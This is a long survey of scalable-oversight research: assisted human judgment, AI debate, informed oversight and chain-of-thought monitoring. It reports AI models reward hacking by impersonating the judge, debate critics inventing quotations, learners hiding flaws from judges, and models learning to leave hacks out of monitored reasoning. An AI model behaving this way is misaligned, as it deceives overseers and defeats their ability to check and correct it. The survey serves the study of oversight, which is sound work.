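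The result assumes that the learner can reach every goal and that people's scores for short pieces are reliable. The learner can only become as good as the goals allow, so someone has to know what a good outline looks like. In the theory, the value of the work is the sum of the rewards for its steps. But a hiring plan's advertisement, test and pay rule might each be harmless and together exclude older applicants, and someone who scored each part alone would give all three full marks.

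### Early experiments

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of novels, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge the results quickly without having read the book, because they could rely on summaries from models trained on the smaller parts. The final summaries were sensible, and another model got competitive results when it used them to answer questions about the books. But the summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

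GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the 5% figure is weak evidence of what models can do now. The method still has a weakness that better models would reduce but not remove. If the summary of chapter three leaves out the murder weapon, someone who judges the next level from the summaries alone can't tell that anything is missing.

Critiques are a more direct form of help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an experiment in which people looked for flaws in answers, with or without critiques written by a model. With the critiques, they found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, with the largest increase in minor flaws, and they gave the answers lower ratings. They adopted about as many critiques from the model as they found in total without it, and edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, though, and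 these findings don't show whether people became better at telling good answers from bad.

The critique model learned from the same pool of people it later assisted, so this was a genuine round of assistance. Such help can catch flaws that people overlook, but probably not flaws that none of them would recognise.

CriticGPT, a later OpenAI system, found bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors, and that the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

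Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The person therefore helped by throwing out false alarms, which fits the idea that checking a specific claim is easier than finding the problem. But the person hardly helped find more bugs, so a bug the critic missed was likely to get through.

### When people already know the model's answer

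More recent experiments measure whether assisted people reach the right answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used models that were right 75% of the time and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Anyone who accepted every answer would score 75%, so people improve accuracy only if they score higher.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after freely questioning a model, which was still significantly worse than the model itself. People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall score implies that they answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

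Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the person may just have agreed with it. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work on a model that was competently deceptive or consistently mistaken.

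Half of the participants had first read model-written arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% versus 69%).

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. All saw the model's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group beat the 75% they could have got by accepting all the model's answers.

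Doing research even made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have trusted the whole answer more whenever they confirmed any part of it. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent the effect. Explanations, which Leike and colleagues hoped would make yes-or-no answers easier to judge, were not enough here. However, most participants were not experts, and specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested research points would help.

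Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this difference may be luck, but it is what one would expect if seeing the model's answer moves both good and bad judges towards the model's accuracy.

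An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who talked with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did worse on factual questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. People may have succeeded by answering from memory when they could and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This is a sensible way to combine what a person and a model know, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person does. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern. People and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

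### Sending each case to the better judge

One way to avoid this problem is to ask people only about the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot. An AI fact-checker and ordinary online raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority verdict of three specially trained raters counted as the truth. The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed.

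The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences, which flatters the result a little.)

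However, routing by confidence misses many errors. These figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were among sentences it was more confident about, which routing never sends to a person.

The researchers then gave ten groups of raters the uncertain sentences, with different parts of the fact-checker's output. Three of the groups show what mattered:

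| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Raters who saw the AI's verdict tended to follow it, so they did very well when it was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. The quotations helped without causing this problem. Raters didn't have to search for the evidence themselves, but they still had to draw their own conclusions. When Jain and colleagues combined this kind of help with routing, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

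Some of that last gain probably came from practice. Raters from earlier experiments could take part again, and their skills had improved. In a later set of experiments, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still worked, with overall accuracy of 90.3% for unaided raters and 90.5% for those who saw quotations. A scheme with several rounds would therefore have to test its assistance again in each one, because help that makes beginners more accurate may make the same people less accurate once they have learned the job.

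### Harder tasks and weaker routing

Fact-checking was a favourable case. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions on fact-checking, expert knowledge, long documents and deception detection. They used 952 test questions to study routing, which assigns each question to either the model or the human raters. On these, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of human raters 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have reached only 77.8%. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, which could easily be chance. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

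Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the model's 37.7% by less than one question out of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

Another of their tests resembles a round of amplification, except that the model split up the questions. It divided each one into about nine parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 on factual searches. It lowered accuracy by about 42 points on graduate-level science and made no difference on deception. These figures are rough because each type had few questions. The deception task was to decide whether an AI system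 was behaving suspiciously, but the model split the conversations by topic, for example into questions about gardening advice. None of the parts concerned the system's behaviour, so answering them correctly could not help. Amplification fails in the same way when the subquestions don't settle the original question.

The largest test so far is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,957 safety-related items and 416 raters. People and AI were almost equally accurate, with groups of three unaided raters right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Routing each item to either the raters or Sonnet could therefore add at most 12.7 percentage points to Sonnet's accuracy, for a total of 78.0%. A perfect choice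 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have reached only 74.9% on the test items. Even fairly unskilled raters can thus contribute something that another AI model doesn't, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

Assistance removed much of this advantage. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without being shown how confident Sonnet was. Others worked through a task that Gemini had divided into parts, and Gemini had often already filled in most of them.

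| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Task divided by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy, assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the items the model got right. With Sonnet's candidates, they made about 220 fewer corrections than the roughly 500 they would have made unaided.

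People judging plans for AI agents also recognised fewer of the unsafe ones when they had help. Unaided raters recognised 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for raters given Gemini's divided tasks and 81.2% for those given Sonnet's candidates, who therefore missed nearly twice as many unsafe plans as the unaided raters. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, so the differences may not be entirely due to the assistance. The unaided raters did far better than people in *Plan-Then-Execute*, who trusted most of the flawed plans. This may be because the raters were looking for danger and the dangers were easier to see.

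Their routers could not recover the loss. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges, even with the best routing rule for each combination chosen after seeing the test results.

The experiments suggest that help makes people more accurate when it gives them something they can check, such as a quotation or the location of a bug, but that they mostly defer to conclusions they can't check. Either kind of help can raise overall accuracy if the assistant is better than the person, so a developer who tracks only overall accuracy could mistake deference for better oversight. The developer can distinguish the two by measuring people's accuracy on cases where the assistant is wrong.

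### More than one round

Apart from the book summaries, these experiments cover at most one round of assistance. None used the assisted verdicts to train a new assistant that then helped the same people with harder work.

Recchia and colleagues tried to turn their participants' methods into better AI judges. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each of the 192 participants in the first experiment, told it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 new questions. Imitating the best participant raised the model's accuracy from its usual 75% to 84.9%, though that person's long conversations may have helped only by making the model reconsider its answer. After the second experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 72 examples of research by the two most accurate people, but it did no better than when they asked it the questions directly. The imitation step in iterated amplification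 may therefore be hard even with a good judge to copy, although 72 examples is very little training data.

There is no clear public case of a laboratory using several rounds to train a product. In 2025 Jain and colleagues listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among techniques proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. This is slightly too strong, since Wu and colleagues used assistants trained at one level to help people judge the next in summarising novels, which is a realistic task. Single rounds are common. Jain and colleagues note that developers already use human judgments to train and test AI raters, and developers can then use those raters to train other models.

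## Does having systems argue help a weaker judge?

In the experiments above, people who could not check an assistant's conclusion mostly accepted it. A second assistant that is rewarded for proving the first one wrong might prevent this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training systems this way. Two copies of a system each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Each copy is trained to win, and only one can. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

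### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose the hiring assistant's plan has 40 rules, and one of them breaks a pay law the head of personnel has never heard of. The assistant claims the plan is legal. Its opponent replies that the pay rule is illegal because it uses candidates' previous salaries. The assistant answers that the law allows this if candidates volunteer the figure, and the opponent points out that the application form won't accept a blank salary field. The head of personnel can now check this by trying to leave the field blank.

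Each reply has narrowed the question until she can settle it in a minute. She didn't need to know the law beforehand or read the other 39 rules. Sampling and amplification failed on this kind of error because nobody pointed it out to her. Debate can catch it if the opponent knows the law and she can look at the form herself.

She also has to wait until the exchange is over before deciding. After the assistant's second statement, she might reasonably have thought the plan was legal. In Irving and colleagues' scheme, a debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure.

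Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. If every claim rests on four others, there are 1,024 claims five levels down, and the judge sees one of them. She can trust the rest only because the opposing debater, who wanted to win, chose to attack that one. This depends on the proposal's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Irving and colleagues prove a version of the idea for a judge that is a fast computer program, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If it checks solutions that someone else proposes, it can answer those in the larger class NP. With a debate whose length also grows polynomially, it can answer those in PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it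 took.

For example, a debater might state how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). The debater also gives a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They then split that half the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies, and say that tests are needed to find out whether debate works with people.

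### Errors that neither side can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people, many about physics problems, with human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, to deal with ambiguity, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. But they found no rule that stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments split up so that neither side can find the error.

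Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Fast tests show that it is not prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the range in half worked for counting primes only because the opponent could count them.

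Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Each step looks fine, so the judge would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the error. She can't reject all such arguments, because a dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument has an error somewhere. In both cases she sees a long argument, one debater who defends it, and another who says it contains an error but can't say where.

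A judge might learn to distrust the argument about RSA-2048 because of its form. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart because both were long. Two honest arguments each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. However, the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the dishonest arguments.

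Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to how experts know things. An expert may be sure of an answer from long experience, but a layperson needs a step-by-step argument, and that experience may not help the expert find a mistake in one. They conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough that only many errors would overturn it. They think the problem also limits iterated amplification, where a person could split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

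One solution is to write out the whole argument. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation, but must supply every step in a form a person could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, which would lose most of the savings in effort that made debate attractive.

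### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but gives the two sides different jobs. The *prover* answers the question and splits the answer into sub-claims. The *estimator* only gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, and never has to find an error. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that sub-claim, and a person judges the last round.

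The prover's reward grows with how far off the estimator's probability was, but only if the prover correctly said whether it was too high or too low. Suppose the prover hides an error in one of ten sub-claims and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error again among ten smaller claims, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation, even though nobody has found the error.

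This has a drawback, because an estimator can also express small doubts about every part of a sound argument, and the prover must still be able to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim has probability at most ε of being wrong.

In their example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works, so the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning that conclusion takes errors in a quarter of the supportive studies. If the errors fall on a random quarter, each supportive study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If a conclusion instead depends on 100 steps all being correct, an error in one random step overturns it. Each step then has a 1% chance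 of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

Safety claims are often fragile in this way. The hiring plan is legal only if all 40 rules are legal, so splitting it rule by rule gives a ρ of 40. At the first meta-level, a set of 300,000 plans is free of catastrophes only if every plan is harmless, which gives a ρ of 300,000. The prover would need a different kind of argument, perhaps that the code generating the plans can't produce certain rules. One stable argument is enough, but nobody knows how often one exists.

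The main theorem has two parts. First, if the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and the split is stable, it can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of levels. Second, for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The second part holds even when the argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects some true claims but doesn't reward obfuscated false ones.

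The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 debates. In ordinary recursive debate with ten sub-claims per level, an opponent who searched at random would find a single error once in 100,000 debates. But the bound on the compute the estimator needs grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim at a level, so arguments have to be split into only a few parts at a time.

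The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its proof constructs the estimator using the right answers, which developers wouldn't have. A further result shows that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly once training settles into an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, but it doesn't show that real training reaches that equilibrium. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, and they treat the human verdict in the last round as the truth. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

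Even a sound debate protocol would be only part of the argument for trusting a system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that could sabotage research inside an AI company. The developers would have to show that the agent has become good at debate, that debating well makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate the remaining errors.

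### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks questions. Consultancy is meant to represent the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a system argues persuasively for whatever answer it has given.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate on difficult reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested longer debates with 19 participants, 12 of whom were members of a university debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. Software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. After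 each round, the judge could stop or accept a small penalty to continue.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions but had language models debate them. For each statement, one model wrote 16 versions and another picked the most persuasive.

Later trials used real-world facts. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views and half sceptical. The most recent trial, Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), involved 507 people in five experiments. Each person judged one question about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or "mirror life". The researchers arranged for about half to start with a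 false belief about the topic.

The table shows how often judges chose the right one of two answers:

| Experiment | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | near 50% | 74% | near 50% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% | 49% | 41% | 58% |

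Judges did nine or ten points better after debate than after consultancy in every experiment. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because nobody answers the consultant's false arguments. In the COVID-19 study, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it. These experiments also don't show that debate beats asking a truthful expert, though debate is useful when nobody knows whether the expert is truthful.

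The gain over working alone varies much more, and it was largest when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate is then partly a search for evidence, since each side has a reason to find and quote whatever hurts the other. If the judge already has the text, debate can only improve her reasoning about it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage in the reading experiments shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence. The head of personnel could be in either position. The assistant may have read 10,000 applications that she hasn't, or she may have the entire plan but not foresee its consequences.

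The 2026 result should be treated with caution because people in the debate group started at 41%, below chance, so anyone who gave up a false belief and guessed would raise the average. The rise from 41% to 50% was about half of the group's improvement. The consultancy group started at 51%, so it had no room to improve this way. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the debate group's final score of 58% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups could be chance.

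Combining verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before debate to 65% afterwards. Group discussion after reading a debate did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

Better debaters seem to help too. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. With human debaters, 46% of the judges' mistakes occurred when the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In another 33%, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing her mind. More skilled debaters could miss less, and judges could learn not to stop so early.

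But skilled debaters can also mislead judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. This shift is almost as large as debate's lead over consultancy.

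The study's design probably exaggerates the danger. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. More importantly, they rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick, which is its role in a debate. The study shows that people are susceptible to rhetoric in debates, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

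### Experiments with model judges

Researchers often use a weak language model as a stand-in for a person, because it is cheap and lets them run thousands of debates. In the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate, compared with 92.5% for a model that could read the story. More persuasive debaters made these judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate.

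Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. When there was no hidden text, though, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question itself, which matches the results with human judges.

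In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at tasks where nothing is hidden. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles. Judges labelled a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, as they would if the labels were training rewards. The stronger model argued for its own solution, and in the debates a critic (another instance of the same model) could agree or disagree with it. Earlier researchers had assigned the answers to be defended.

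They scored the judges on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem itself:

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
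| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept doing its own checking. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. People in the earlier experiments made much the same mistake when they followed an assistant's verdict. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also used the most capable models.

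Most of the benefit on these tasks came from the critic's opening statement, a single independent critique much like CriticGPT's. In the successful pairs, removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This fits poorly with the theory that debate works by narrowing the dispute over many rounds. However, the judges could run through a program or a puzzle themselves, so they may not have needed the dispute narrowed any further.

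Debate can also make a model judge worse. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Results from model judges are therefore poor evidence about people, and vice versa.

### What happens when the debaters train

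Unlike these experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. One of Google's Gemini models learned to solve mathematics problems, and its only reward was the verdict of a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed throughout training. In some runs, a second copy of the model being trained criticised each solution and earned whatever reward the first copy lost. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

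Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the overoptimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra percentage points, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

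Lengthening the debate by letting the solver reply to the critic made a weakened judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, though the extra reply had made no difference with the normal judge. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. This gives some support to the idea that narrowing a dispute helps most when the judge can't settle the question alone, which is the situation debate is meant for.

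The critic was not especially honest, however. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Against the weakened judge, it often invented quotations. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think training with debate leads players to fool the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

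Human judges may need similar protection, since extra length was one of the tricks that Liu and colleagues tested on people. But a word limit also restricts honest critics. In 150 words, an opponent could easily point out the compulsory salary field, but might struggle to explain how several individually legal rules combine to exclude older applicants.

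## Can people judge how a learner reasons as well as what it proposes?

An opponent in a debate can only point out flaws that it can find, and some flaws don't show in the plan. Suppose the hiring assistant tries 10,000 formulas for ranking CVs and keeps the one that best predicts performance ratings. Its calculations show that this formula predicts best because it marks down people who are likely to take parental leave. The formula contains only weights for gaps between jobs, evening courses and distance from the office. The head of personnel and a second assistant that reads only the formula don't see those calculations, so both may approve the formula.

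In 2016 Paul Christiano called the task of closing this gap *informed oversight*. A judge is informed if she can work out everything the learner knows about how good its proposal is. If she can't, flaws that only the learner knows about go unpunished, and training reinforces them whenever they raise the score. Demski thought higher meta-levels would need *transparency*, meaning tools for seeing inside a learner, and he named informed oversight as an alternative.

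### Knowing what the learner knows

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia-style entry, states the condition formally. The learner takes an action y, the judge gives it a reward B(y), and U(y) is how good the action really is by the judge's standards. If B(y) is an *efficient estimate* of U(y) relative to the learner, then maximising the reward amounts to doing what the judge wants. Roughly, this means the learner can't predict the judge's errors from anything it knows. A judge whose scores are randomly two points too high or too low meets the condition, because the learner can't exploit mistakes it can't foresee, but a judge who always gives half a point too much to plans with a particular hidden flaw fails it.

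The judge can fail the condition even if she is smarter than the learner. In Christiano's example of plagiarism in art, a painter who copies an obscure picture knows it is a copy, while a much more knowledgeable critic might have to search every collection in the world to find out. But the judge doesn't need to understand everything the learner does, only the facts it has picked up that bear on the proposal. Christiano thought linear regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data, probably contains no facts that its user lacks, even though running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

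Showing the judge the learner's thought process could help, but *informed oversight*, a forum post on the same problem, objects that she would then have to understand something about how the learner thinks. A list of 10,000 calculations wouldn't help a head of personnel much if she couldn't tell which of them mattered.

The learner could instead explain itself. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a scheme of Christiano's in which the learner earns the judge's score for its action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. This scheme can fail when a good explanation lowers the score. Suppose the biased formula earns 8 points if the assistant leaves out the bias and 3 if it explains it. With a bonus of 2, explaining the bias earns a total of 5, so the assistant still does better by leaving it out. A bonus above 5 would solve this case, but the developers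 would have to know how many points the assistant gains by hiding each flaw. They would also need a way to measure how informative an explanation is without knowing what it omits.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes compensating for rare detection by raising the penalty as the chance of detection falls. If a bias gains the assistant 5 points and an inspection has a 1% chance of exposing it, a penalty of more than 500 points makes the bias a net loss on average. But if inspections wrongly accuse one honest plan in 1,000, that penalty takes an average of half a point from each honest plan. The method also needs some chance of detection. The head of personnel cannot catch a breach of a pay law she has never heard of, so no finite penalty would deter it.

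### Correcting the reasoning

Demski later called for *process-level feedback*, feedback on how a learner reached an answer. Two versions of the hiring assistant might both propose asking every candidate the same questions, one because such interviews predict performance and the other because it has learned that the head of personnel approves anything described as "structured". Anyone judging only the plans has to give both the same score, but the second assistant will eventually describe a bad plan as structured. Demski argued that feedback on outputs can't eliminate manipulation of the judge, whereas people could point out examples of the right and wrong kinds of reasoning.

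The examples have to teach the learner something general, which doesn't happen automatically. Suppose a learner gives ten manipulative ways of reasoning a probability of 1% each, and a person rules one out. Standard Bayesian updating spreads the freed 1% across everything that remains, so each of the other nine rises to about 1.01%. The person would have to find and rule out every one. Demski wanted the learner to treat the verdict as evidence about the whole family of similar ways of reasoning, but then the learner has to decide what belongs to the family, and a learner that already reasons badly may define it in whatever way suits it.

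He also thought people could not realistically provide enough of this feedback without powerful transparency tools. With weak tools, people can label only very simple examples, and the learner has to generalise from them to reasoning that nobody can follow.

### Reading what the learner writes

Since then, people have gained a source of evidence about reasoning that they can read without special tools. Many language models now write out their working, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to check another's chain of thought for reward hacking on programming tasks. *CoT Monitoring* reports that this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The older model GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini in this way, which matters because recursive oversight has to rely on judges that are weaker than the learner. But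 since the monitor was a model, the result shows only that the text contains evidence of reward hacking, not that a person would find that evidence in hundreds of pages.

The natural next step is to penalise bad reasoning during training, which would be process-level feedback in its simplest form. The OpenAI researchers found that this made their agents more capable and better aligned as long as the training didn't optimise hard against the monitor. A training run at Google shows what can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

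- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

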